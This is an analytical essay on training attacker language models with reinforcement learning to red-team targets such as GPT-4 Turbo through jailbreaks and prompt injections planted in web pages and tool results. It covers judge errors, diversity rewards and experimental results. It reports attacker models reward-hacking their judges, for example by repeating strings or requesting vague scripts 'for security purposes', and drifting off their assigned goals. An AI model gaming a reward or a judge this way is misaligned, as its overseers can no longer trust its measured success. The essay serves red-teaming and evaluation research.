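When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can credit as many false successes as real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly credits 2% of the 980 failures. That adds about 20 false successes, so about half of the attacks that training reinforces actually failed. If the judge's mistakes are random, they mostly add noise and slow the attacker's learning. If the wrongly credited attacks share a feature the attacker can reproduce, training will lead it to produce more of them.

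In one test from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defences against jailbreaks and injections, the attacker chose both the term the target was supposed to produce and the text around it. The attacker quickly learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score without making the target do anything an adversary would want.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives another example. Its malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because deciding whether code is malicious is difficult. The attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described script "for security purposes", and ordinary code earned the full reward.

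Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker might find weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. They have seen "some encouraging anecdotal evidence" that narrower criteria reduce this problem, but they still call it an open problem. The malware case offers similar evidence. Its researchers found no significant reward hacking after they switched to many goals, each with five yes/no questions written by a language model. However, they changed the number of goals and the attacker's instructions at the same time, and they looked for hacking by reading samples, so the questions may not fully explain the result.

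A narrow criterion helps only if the judge sticks to it. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where the team trains attackers against the filters around a financial assistant. The paper gives an invented example in which the attacker's goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The reply gives away somebody's email address and phone number but no recipe. The judge counts this harmful reply as a success, even though it teaches the attacker nothing about getting recipes.

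The bank's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the goal and its criterion. The team picked out 274 attacks that the judge had scored as successes but whose explanations suggested it had credited the wrong thing. One researcher reviewed them and found that all 274 had missed their goals. Because the team selected suspicious cases, this doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that a strong model with a specific criterion can still make this mistake repeatedly.

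A smaller model called Jev, which makes decisions without writing explanations, rejected 223 of the 274. It also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in ordinary use, so some of those rejections reflect general strictness. Liu and colleagues at the bank have not yet tested whether replacing the judge during training produces a better attacker. As a simpler precaution, they count an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as a failure and leave it out of the update, so an attacker can't earn reward by crashing the system. OpenAI's GPT-Red also has validity checks.

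*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judges on the same replies and compared their verdicts with human labels for 1,040 replies. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.81 for a yes/no judge with stated criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation model. The moderation model missed 35 of the 48 real successes and wrongly counted 45 other replies as successes, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

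This supports the rule-based half of the jailbreak reward and counts against the other half, the moderation score. An attacker trained on the moderation score could earn some reward for a refusal if the subject was alarming enough. The comparison is limited because one person wrote all the labels and the judges' instructions differed in more than their criteria. Rule-based judges could also make a similar mistake. A target that replies "The page told me to say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so I ignored it" has resisted the injection, but a judge might well mark the reply as answering the question.

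All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, mostly clear failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrates on difficult cases like the other 112. People labelled 6,642 replies from five kinds of attack on four models, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One of these judges checks for the specific behaviour requested, and its accuracy on replies to plain requests was 45% for one target and 58% for another.

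This sample already excluded the obvious refusals, so the figures reveal little about how judges handle an average reply. They may be more relevant to training, because an attacker under reinforcement learning also learns to produce whatever one judge accepts, and its output could come to resemble this filtered sample. Using several judges may not help much, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

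The same errors affect published results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a test in which a rule-based judge scored an attack as succeeding 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet. If the same judge supplies both the reward and the reported success rate, a high rate could mean that the attacker has learned to beat the target or to produce outputs that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

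Where possible, it is safest to score an attack by checking its outcome directly. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains one agent to attack another and measures success by the state of the environment after the conversation. A language model adds a smaller reward for coherent strategy, and multiplicative penalties for refusals and gibberish reduce the total. Removing the language model's reward lowered success on the hardest unseen tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%, so a fallible judge can still be useful when it does not decide what counts as success.

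Some injection goals allow a similar check. For example, a few lines of code can detect whether a reply includes a link to a given address, without using a language model as a judge. There is no such check for whether a reply urges daily exercise, so for goals like that someone still has to read a sample of the replies that the judge accepted.

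## Repeated attempts and rewards for a different style

Despite the similarity reward, an attacker can use one template for every goal. Beutel and colleagues saw this in attackers that made a single attempt per goal. The attacks they print for the four trivia questions are all roughly the same polite sentence with a different question in the middle. When they asked such an attacker to keep trying, its tenth attack on each goal was almost identical to its first. To address this, they use multi-step reinforcement learning, in which the attacker makes several attempts at a goal, sees its earlier ones and earns a reward for making new ones that differ from them.

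### Five attempts at one goal

Beutel and colleagues set up the training as a conversation, with a short program in the user's role:

1. The attacker receives a goal and an example attack, and writes its first attack.
2. The target responds and the judge scores the response.
3. The program reports success if the reward was above 0.1 and failure otherwise, then asks for a new and different prompt for the same goal.
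4. The attacker writes another attack, with its earlier attacks and their results in its prompt.
5. The target and judge do their part again, and the program also computes a diversity reward. If that reward is below 0.5, its next message adds that the attack was too similar to past successes.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the attacker has made five attempts in training, or ten in testing.

The program's messages give the attacker scores but not the target's responses, so when an attack fails, the attacker can't tell whether the target refused to follow the planted instruction or overlooked it.

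The similarity reward applies only to the first attempt. On later attempts, the attacker can move away from the example, and only the success score keeps it directed at the goal.

In testing, the attacker always picks the most probable next token rather than sampling, so any difference between its attempts must come from the growing history in its prompt. In attempts six to ten, that history is longer than any used in training.

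### No credit for later attempts

When reinforcement learning covers several steps, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much credit a step gets for the rewards that follow it:

credit for attempt n = rₙ + γrₙ₊₁ + γ²rₙ₊₂ + …

Beutel and colleagues set γ to 0 for simplicity, so each attempt gets credit only for its own reward and the attacker can't learn to plan. Suppose an attacker could open with an ordinary attack and earn 0.3 on each of three attempts, or open with a probe that earns 0.05 but reveals enough to earn 0.6 on each of the next two. With γ at 0, training favours the ordinary opening, which gets 0.3 against the probe's 0.05. If γ were 0.6, the probe would get 0.63 and the ordinary opening 0.59, so training would favour the probe.

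In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with credit across attempts, using a γ of 0.6. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. In Minesweeper, it won 44.1% of games on the first attempt and 74.4% within three. The best conventionally trained agent won more games on the first attempt, 52.0%, but only 55.1% within three. The reflections account for some of the difference, so a test that varied γ gives better evidence of its effect. The best value was about 0.6 for a box-pushing puzzle and a shopping task, and 0.9 for Minesweeper, where early moves reveal more.

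However, a γ of 0 doesn't eliminate exploration. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents with no credit from one episode to the next. On a task like choosing between slot machines, the agents still tried different options, with little loss in performance. They acted almost at random while their history was uninformative and became less random as evidence built up. On a grid task that required finding a path to a goal, removing the credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

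Red-teaming is probably closer to the slot machines, because each attack is self-contained and gets its own score. The attacker also gets a diversity reward directly for trying something new. But it can't learn to accept a low score on one attempt to gain information, a problem Beutel and colleagues leave to future work.

### Distance from the closest earlier attempt

In its simplest form, the diversity reward for attempt T is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier attempt at the same goal:

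R_diversity = 1 − max sim(pₜ, p_T), over all t < T

Here pₜ is an earlier attack and sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

Using the highest similarity instead of the average prevents the attacker from alternating between two templates. If it alternates for five attempts, and attacks have a similarity of 1 within a template and 0 between templates, the average distance over the ten pairs is 0.6. Five attacks that all differ from one another by 0.6 have the same average. The reward above distinguishes the two cases because the alternating attacker earns 0 for each of its third, fourth and fifth attempts.

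Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, observed this problem when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. When they used average distance as the diversity score, two cities dominated the model's 100 recommendations. Their method instead rewards the volume that the embeddings span, which is zero if any two embeddings are identical. It produced a much wider range of cities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains models to give varied responses, also uses the distance to the closest alternative.

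Beutel and colleagues compare each attack with all earlier attempts, including failures. This discourages the attacker from refining an attack that nearly worked, since a slightly changed version would earn a low diversity reward even if it succeeded. The history is therefore more useful for avoiding earlier attacks than for improving them. Comparing only with earlier successes would allow refinement, but the attacker could then repeat a failed attack without lowering its diversity reward.

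The reward also doesn't compare attacks on different goals, which was the original problem. An attacker could learn to use the same five templates on every goal and still get the full diversity reward. The printed attacks suggest something like this happened. On most goals, the attacker trained for style diversity opens with a polite request to put something at the start of the response, and its tenth attempts share another pattern. Comparing each attack with those from earlier batches, as some other methods do, would penalise this repetition.

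### Removing the goal from the comparison

An attack's embedding reflects its subject more than its method. To measure this, *CoFiBreak* had a language model write attacks for 50 goals using several named strategies. With one embedding model, attacks that shared a goal and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, and changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing the goal made between two and five times as much difference as changing the strategy. An attacker rewarded for raw embedding distance can therefore gain more by straying from its goal than by finding a new strategy.

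Beutel and colleagues deal with this by treating an embedding as the sum of a goal part and a style part, and comparing only the style parts. They estimate the goal part from the example attacks in the current batch:

1. Compute the embedding of every example attack in the batch.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that span the same space as those embeddings. This is a QR decomposition, and the directions form the columns of a matrix Q.
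3. Build the projection matrix P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ. Because the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and P is simply QQᵀ.
4. For each attack p with embedding φ(p), subtract the part that lies in the goal space: φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P.
5. Compute the diversity reward as before, using φ_style in place of φ.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and a batch has two example attacks, one about the capital of Australia with embedding (1, 0, 0) and one about daily exercise with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first direction is (1, 0, 0). The second comes from subtracting the part of (0.6, 0.8, 0) that lies along the first, which is (0.6, 0, 0). That leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by its length of 0.8 gives (0, 1, 0). The goal space is therefore the plane of the first two numbers, and removing it from an embedding leaves only the third number.

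| Attack | Goal | Style | Embedding | After removing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capital of Australia | Polite request | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | (0, 0, 0.28) |
| B | Daily exercise | Polite request | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0, 0.28) |
| C | Capital of Australia | Blunt order | (0.96, 0, −0.28) | (0, 0, −0.28) |

Attacks A and B use the same template for different goals. Their original similarity is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, so they look very different. After the subtraction they are identical, with a similarity of 1. A and C have the same goal but different styles, and the subtraction lowers their similarity from 0.84 to −1. If the attacker wrote C after A, the reward would be 0.16 with the original embeddings and 2 with the style parts.

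The reward never compares A with B, because they have different goals. That comparison matters when the same subtraction is used to measure the style diversity of a whole set of attacks. ADV-LLM, one of the attackers *CoFiBreak* tested, had a diversity of 0.30 across goals, not far below the 0.34 to 0.41 of the others. With the goals removed, it had 0.004 while every other attacker had at least 0.17, so nearly all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety came from the list of goals.

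### A reward relative to the batch

The highest similarity tends to rise as the history grows, since a fifth attempt has four chances to resemble an earlier one and a second attempt has only one. Beutel and colleagues therefore normalise the raw rewards over each batch and pass the result through a sigmoid with a slope of 5:

z = (r − μ) / (s + 0.1)

R_diversity = 1 / (1 + e^(−5z))

Here r is the raw reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the raw rewards in the batch. If a batch mixes second and fifth attempts, the fifth attempts will still tend to score lower. Normalising rewards separately for each attempt number would avoid that.

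The smoothing term of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from changing the reward much. In a batch with a standard deviation of 0.01, an attack 0.01 above the mean gets 0.61, instead of the 0.99 it would get without smoothing.

Normalisation makes the reward relative to the batch. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack with a raw reward of 0.4 earns 0.92 when the batch mean is 0.3, but only 0.08 when the mean is 0.5. As the attacker becomes more varied, it has to keep improving to earn the same reward. The average reward stays around 0.5 throughout training, so it can't be used to tell whether diversity is rising.

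If every attack in a batch repeats an earlier one, all the raw rewards are equal and every attack gets 0.5. The reward penalises an attack only for being less varied than the rest of its batch, so it does not discourage a batch that is uniformly repetitive. An attack that breaks the pattern can earn nearly double the reward, but a collapsed attacker rarely produces one.

The cut-off in the program's messages falls at the same point. If the program uses the normalised reward, its messages will label roughly half the attacker's attempts as too similar, however varied they are.

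Multiplying by this reward can also make novelty outweigh success. A familiar attack with a P(yes) of 0.8 and a diversity reward of 0.08 earns about 0.06, while a novel one with a P(yes) of 0.1 and a diversity reward of 0.92 earns about 0.09. *CoFiBreak* prevents this by giving credit for diversity only to attacks whose success score exceeds 0.45. When it lowered the threshold to zero in a small test, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate fell from 67% to 41%.

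### Whether goal and style can be separated

The subtraction works perfectly in the example because goal and style occupy separate directions. Some evidence from other uses of embeddings supports the general idea. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that identify a document's language or source, so that similarity would depend on content. In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose closest match was correct rose from 18% to 83%. Clustering of bills and newspaper articles improved with all ten embedding models they tried.

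Their task was easier in one respect, because they had a label for what they wanted to remove. They also show that removing an unwanted attribute can distort the content when the two are correlated. Goals and styles are often correlated. If the goal is to make the target talk like a pirate, pirate vocabulary belongs to the goal space, so an attacker that switched from plain English to pirate talk would get too little reward for the change.

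A bigger difficulty is that the example attacks have styles of their own. In the invented case their third number was zero, but real examples have particular wording, and part of it ends up in the goal space. If the example about Australia had the same embedding as attack A, the subtraction would leave nothing of A. An attack that closely copied the example would leave a small remainder, mostly noise. Cosine similarity ignores the length of these remainders, so two near-copies could appear to have very different styles.

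*CoFiBreak* uses a method called LEACE, which takes several attacks on each goal and removes from their embeddings only the directions that let a linear model predict an attack's goal. Wording that appears equally often with every goal doesn't help with that prediction, so LEACE keeps it. Some information about the goal may remain in a form that a linear model can't detect. Training without this step lowered diversity from 0.26 to 0.22, even when measured on the original embeddings, and raised the success rate from 67% to 71%. The test covered only 30 goals with five attacks each, so the change in success could easily be chance.

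Batch size also affects the measure. Beutel and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that represents each text with 1,536 numbers. A batch of 32 different examples removes up to 32 directions, and one of 512 removes up to 512. A style direction unrelated to the goals would lose on average about 2% of its squared length with the batch of 32 and a third with the batch of 512. A small batch removes less of the style, but it covers few subjects, so drifting to a subject outside the batch counts as a new style. Estimating the goal space once, from a large fixed set of goals with several differently worded attacks on each, would make the measure more stable.

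### Cheap ways to look different

Everything left after the subtraction counts as style, even if it doesn't affect how an attack works. The length penalty discourages padding, but it is tiny for a few words of slang. In the printed examples, many of the tenth attempts by the attacker trained for style diversity end in a jokey or slangy remark, while the request itself has changed much less. These attacks differ in tone, but a developer looking for a new weakness would probably count them as one method.

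Other measures of diversity can also improve while the attacks stay essentially the same. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) trains attackers for prompt injection. Adding a reward for embedding distance lowered the average similarity of attacks from 0.65 to 0.36, with a 99% success rate, but the researchers read the attacks and found the same core instruction with irrelevant text added. A language model that rated the attacks' similarity did not detect this, and its score fell from 0.96 to 0.01.

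*Forty Shades of Blue* warns that wordy or superficially different responses can exploit a diversity reward. Like *CoFiBreak*, it gives no diversity reward to responses below a quality threshold. A threshold stops failed attacks from earning the reward, but it doesn't prevent padding, because a padded attack can still succeed.

Another option is to replace distance with a judgement about whether two texts differ in a way that matters. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a model to make that judgement, so that rewording alone earns less. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that embedding distance doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or kinds of harm, and bases its reward directly on those categories. *CoFiBreak*'s evaluation counts how many of 397 named tactics appear in successful attacks, and a judge must quote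 at least 15 characters from the attack as evidence for each one. Irrelevant text is less likely to raise that count, but new tactics aren't counted because the list is fixed.

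## What the experiments found

Beutel and colleagues tested the full design in 2024, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. They trained each kind of attacker three times. Each attacker then made ten attempts at every held-out goal, even if its training had allowed only one, and the tables below average over all ten. The team also gave the same prompts to the attacker model as it was before this training. This prompted attacker never learns from its results, so the gap between it and the trained attackers shows how much training added.

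The paper loosely calls its diversity measure cosine similarity, but higher values mean more varied attacks.

### Injections: much more success, little loss of variety

The injection attacks went into web pages during training and into the results of function calls during testing. These results are the data a model gets back when it uses another program. The test goals were also new to the attackers. Each attacker made 11,020 attempts across 1,102 test goals. The ± figures show the spread across the three training runs.

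| Attacker | Success rate | Approximate successes | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2% | 220 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Single-step training | 32% ± 10 | 3,530 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 42% ± 4 | 4,630 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step training with style reward | 35% ± 3 | 3,860 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

These are the strongest results for the two-stage design. Training made the attacks at least 15 times as successful, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20 or 0.21. By contrast, 78% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker contained the same word when its success rate reached 42%. These success rates come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so some of the successes could be judging errors.

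Beutel and colleagues credit multi-step training with making the attacks more varied, based on how diversity changes from one attempt to the next. They compared all the attacks made at the same attempt number and found that those of the multi-step attackers became more varied over the ten attempts, while those of the single-step attacker did not. Average diversity was nearly the same, at 0.21 for the single-step attacker and 0.20 for both multi-step attackers, so the multi-step attackers must have started out less varied. Someone who wants only one attack per goal would gain no variety from multi-step training and might lose some.

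The prompted attacker has the highest style diversity, 0.78, but this figure is probably inflated. For six of the seven goals with printed attacks, its first attack begins by copying the example almost word for word. The noise left over from such near-copies can count as a difference in style under this measure.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation model gave the target's reply a score of at least 0.5 in any harm category. This score doesn't depend on the attack's goal, so they could include two older methods. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, as used by Perez and colleagues, with a reward based only on the moderation score and the length penalty. The other was a curiosity method, which also penalises attacks for resembling those from earlier batches. Each attacker made 6,540 attempts, ten for each of the 654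 test goals.

| Attacker | Success rate | Approximate successes | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1% | 65 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% ± 5 | 6,280 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 4,510 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Single-step training | 89% ± 5 | 5,820 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step training | 86% ± 9 | 5,620 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
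| Multi-step training with style reward | 79% ± 13 | 5,170 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The 6,280 successes from ordinary reinforcement learning include very few distinct attacks. In the printed examples, this attacker responds to two different goals with the same prompt, word for word, on both its first and its tenth attempt. The full method, in the last row, has about 1,100 fewer successes but seven times the diversity.

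The full method's diversity of 0.14 is higher than it sounds, because the team's embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, gives high similarities to almost any two texts. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user complained that a sentence about a recession and one about tulips had a similarity of 0.70. If that is typical of unrelated texts, the practical maximum for diversity is about 0.3. The full method would then be at nearly half of the maximum and the prompted attacker at about four-fifths.

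The curiosity attacker usually succeeded on its first attempt and less often after that. Its score of 0.08 is four times that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues judged its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". The printed examples are strings of loosely related words, and most of the words stay the same from goal to goal.

### Attackers that ignored their goals

The moderation score measures whether GPT-4 Turbo produced something harmful, but not whether it produced what the attacker was supposed to elicit. Beutel and colleagues also judged the jailbreaks against their assigned goals, and success rates were far lower. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 0% of the time and the curiosity method 1%. The single-step attacker succeeded in 15% of 6,540 attempts, and the multi-step attackers in 3%.

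OpenAI's announcement gives the example of brainstorming kinds of illicit advice, then training an attacker to trick ChatGPT into giving each one. In these experiments, however, the attacker usually got GPT-4 Turbo to produce something other than what the goal specified. The jailbreak reward averaged the moderation score with the answer to the goal's yes/no question, so the attackers mostly learned to raise only the moderation score, which was easier than satisfying both.

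The two multi-step attackers did worse than the single-step one, even though all three had the same success reward. This is probably because the similarity reward applies only to the first attempt. A single-step attacker that has to keep going tends to repeat its first attack, which training had kept close to the example. A multi-step attacker is free of that constraint from the second attempt on, and the diversity reward encourages it to move away from its earlier attempts. The printed jailbreaks fit this explanation. On their first attempts, both multi-step attackers work a few words from the goal into a request about some other crime, and by the tenth attempt they no longer include those words.

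So part of the extra diversity in the jailbreak table probably comes from attackers changing the subject. Varied harmful replies can still reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but changing the subject defeats the purpose of the first stage, which was to let the developer decide what the attacks would be about.

Beutel and colleagues say in the abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version that multi-step training increases diversity "with only a marginal decrease in effectiveness". Success fell from 89% to 86% by the moderation score, or to 79% with the style reward, but it fell by four-fifths when judged by the assigned goals.

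The paper doesn't report how often the prompted attacker achieved its assigned goals. Its 1% success rate comes from the moderation model, which might not flag a reply that fulfils a milder goal, so it is unclear whether training made the jailbreak attackers any better at achieving their assigned goals.

### Which reward preserved variety?

Beutel and colleagues also trained jailbreak attackers with parts of the reward removed, using one run for each configuration. The attacker was about as repetitive as under ordinary reinforcement learning when it had the goal's yes/no question but no similarity reward. It was much more varied when it had the similarity reward but no goal question. Adding multi-step training to both rewards produced some further variety but made the attacks slightly less successful.

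This result conflicts with the paper's claim that goal-specific rewards are a main source of variety. However, the experiment tested a weak form of those rewards. The attacker could ignore the yes/no question and still do well, so removing the question made little difference. The result is better evidence about the effect of averaging the two scores than about the effect of scoring each attack against its own goal.

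Injection doesn't have this problem because the success score depends entirely on the answer to the yes/no question. An attack that ignores its goal earns almost no reward, however strange the target's reply. The 32% to 42% in the injection table are therefore rates of achieving the assigned goal, and should be compared with the 3% and 15% for jailbreaks. The reward explains only part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and answering a stray question about the capital of Australia is much less serious than explaining how to commit a crime.

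The same feature makes the effect of the goal reward hard to isolate in the injection experiments, because without that reward the attacker would have no success signal. The team could have removed the similarity reward instead to test whether goal-specific scoring alone preserves variety, but they report this kind of ablation only for jailbreaks.

### What three runs can establish

The curiosity method had an average success rate of 69% ± 42, but few individual attackers are likely to score near that average. The paper doesn't define its ± figures. They are most likely standard deviations, because 42 points is too large to be a standard error for three rates between 0% and 100%. Two runs above 90% and one near 20% would give these numbers, so someone who trains one curiosity attacker could get a very successful one or a nearly useless one.

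The thousands of attempts don't reduce this uncertainty. They measure precisely how well a particular trained attacker performs, but a comparison between training methods has only three attackers on each side. If the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between two averages is:

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)

Multi-step training beat single-step training by 0.10 on injection success. The standard error of this difference is √((0.04² + 0.10²) / 3), or about 0.06, so the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. With so few runs, it would need to be about 3 or more to be convincing. The table applies the same calculation to some other comparisons.

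| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak diversity, single-step over ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.01 | 7.0 |
| Jailbreak diversity, full method over curiosity | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| Jailbreak diversity, multi-step over single-step | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Injection success, multi-step over single-step | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Injection style diversity, with over without the style reward | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
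| Jailbreak style diversity, with over without the style reward | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

The design clearly produced more varied jailbreaks than ordinary reinforcement learning, and probably more than the curiosity method. On injections, the increase from 2% to at least 32% is far too large to be chance. The evidence for multi-step training is weaker, though the single-run ablation also supports it. The style reward raised style diversity in both tasks, but differences between runs could easily explain the increase.

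### Choosing what to count

Ordinary reinforcement learning and multi-step training both reached 100% on jailbreaks, using the moderation score, when a goal counted as achieved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. This measure might suit a developer who needs only one working attack per goal, but it doesn't show whether an attacker found one kind of attack or several.

Counting the best of many attempts can also distort comparisons between methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. Their method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The paper also reports a test in which Llama 2 7B received each plain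 request 50 times, with the randomness turned up. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% against the same model, under a slightly different judge.

Beutel and colleagues gave every attacker ten attempts, which avoids the most obvious unfairness, but they turned off random sampling, so the prompted attacker mostly repeated itself. Ten independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have produced at least one success on about 10% of the jailbreak goals, still far below 100%. But a team with a small budget could sample a prompted attacker hundreds of times instead of training one, and this comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

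The judge affects the comparison too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose two attackers each have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge's TPR is 90% for both. If its FPR is 2% for one attacker and 30% for the other, it will report success rates of about 11% and 36%.

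This warning usually concerns comparisons between different targets or attack methods, but it also applies here because the prompted attacker, unlike the others, had not been trained to satisfy the judge. Some of the gap between 1% and 96% on jailbreaks could therefore come from replies that the moderation model wrongly flags, though this is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Training for goals of an unfamiliar kind

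The held-out goals in these experiments came from the same generator or dataset as the training goals, so they were new but not very different. In April 2026, NVIDIA's Aishwarya Padmakumar and three colleagues reported a harder test in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an attacker mostly on goals involving offensive speech, then tested it mostly on goals involving code.

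They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. It includes detectors, programs that check a reply for one particular behaviour, often by searching for a pattern of characters. The NVIDIA team withheld these detectors during training, because a developer worried about a new kind of misbehaviour may not have one yet. Their training works as follows:

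1. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, receives a short description of a goal. It writes 100 specific examples of the goal, 20 ways to disguise a request for it and five yes/no questions that serve as a rubric for judging replies.
2. A template combines the goal, one of the examples and one disguise method into an instruction for the attacker.
3. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, writes an attack in a fixed format, along with the reply it expects.
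4. The target answers the attack, and a judge uses the rubric to decide whether it succeeded.
5. The attacker receives a reward of −0.2 if its output doesn't follow the format, 0 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds.

With 100 examples and 20 disguises, one goal can produce up to 2,000 different instructions. The training set had 36,220 instructions. The update compares each attack with the rest of its group, as in Tava's experiments. Each group here has five attacks.

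As in the design by Beutel and colleagues, a model first generates varied material, and reinforcement learning then makes the attacks effective. But the specific examples here describe what to ask for instead of showing attacks. This design also lacks a similarity reward and a sequence of attempts, so the variety has to come mainly from the instructions.

The paper lists 15 training goals, including insults, threats, profanity and a few unusual ones such as Windows 10 product keys. It also lists six goals held out from training, including malware, hidden control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import nonexistent software packages. Tests on the training goals used 1,000 new instructions, and the large Qwen model applied the rubrics. Tests on the held-out goals used 29,400 instructions and measured success with garak's detectors.

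The team trained attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B. They selected the attacker with the highest average success rate on the training goals when tested against Qwen and Gemma. It had been trained with Gemma as both target and judge. Its success rate was 85% on the training goals but only 29% on the held-out goals, compared with 34% and 21% for the untrained model.

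The best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 37.8% on held-out goals, higher than that of the attacker the selection rule chose. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, and the team suspects overfitting after the first pass. A developer who wants an attacker for unfamiliar goals should probably keep a few kinds of goal out of training and use them to decide when to stop.

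Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B had a much higher success rate than the prompted attacker in the experiments by Beutel and colleagues, even though it had been through safety training. Its targets were smaller models than GPT-4 Turbo, and its detailed instructions told it how to disguise its request. Beutel and colleagues had warned that a safety-trained attacker might refuse to take part. Qwen3-8B succeeded often enough at the start for reinforcement learning to work, so the warning doesn't hold for every safety-trained model.

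### Zeros that say little about the attacker

Success rates varied widely around the average for held-out goals. On some goals, both the untrained and the trained attackers succeeded exactly 0% of the time. The NVIDIA team traced this to the first stage. When the large model expanded a goal into specific examples, it sometimes changed the goal so much that the attacker pursued one thing while the detector checked for another.

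One such goal was to get the target to leak data through the address of an image. The detector checked the reply for an image, but the generated instructions didn't make clear that the reply had to contain one. Better reinforcement learning could not have fixed this, because the attacker never received the right goal. Any two-stage design carries this risk if a model writes the goals and something else decides success. A mismatch is less likely when the same model writes both the instruction and the criterion, as in the injection experiments, but both could drift from what the developer meant.

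The malware detector missed some programs written in Python and all those in PowerShell, a language it had no patterns for. It also wrongly flagged replies in which the target refused the actual request but provided code for a related or harmless part of it. The team notes that it often takes a security expert to decide whether such a partial answer is dangerous.

These problems make the drop from 85% to 29% hard to interpret. The held-out goals were unfamiliar, but they also had a different, stricter test of success, and the attacker had already learned to satisfy the rubrics used to test the training goals. Comparing trained and untrained attackers on the held-out goals is more reliable, because both faced the same detectors and faulty instructions.

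### Variety in NVIDIA's attacks

The NVIDIA team measured diversity separately for each training goal, using only successful attacks. On average, the best trained attackers were slightly less varied than the untrained model, but their diversity did not collapse as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, even without a similarity reward. This is some evidence that varied instructions and goal-specific scoring can preserve much of the variety by themselves, although the jailbreak ablation seemed to show otherwise. In the NVIDIA experiments, attackers had no general harm score as an alternative source of reward.

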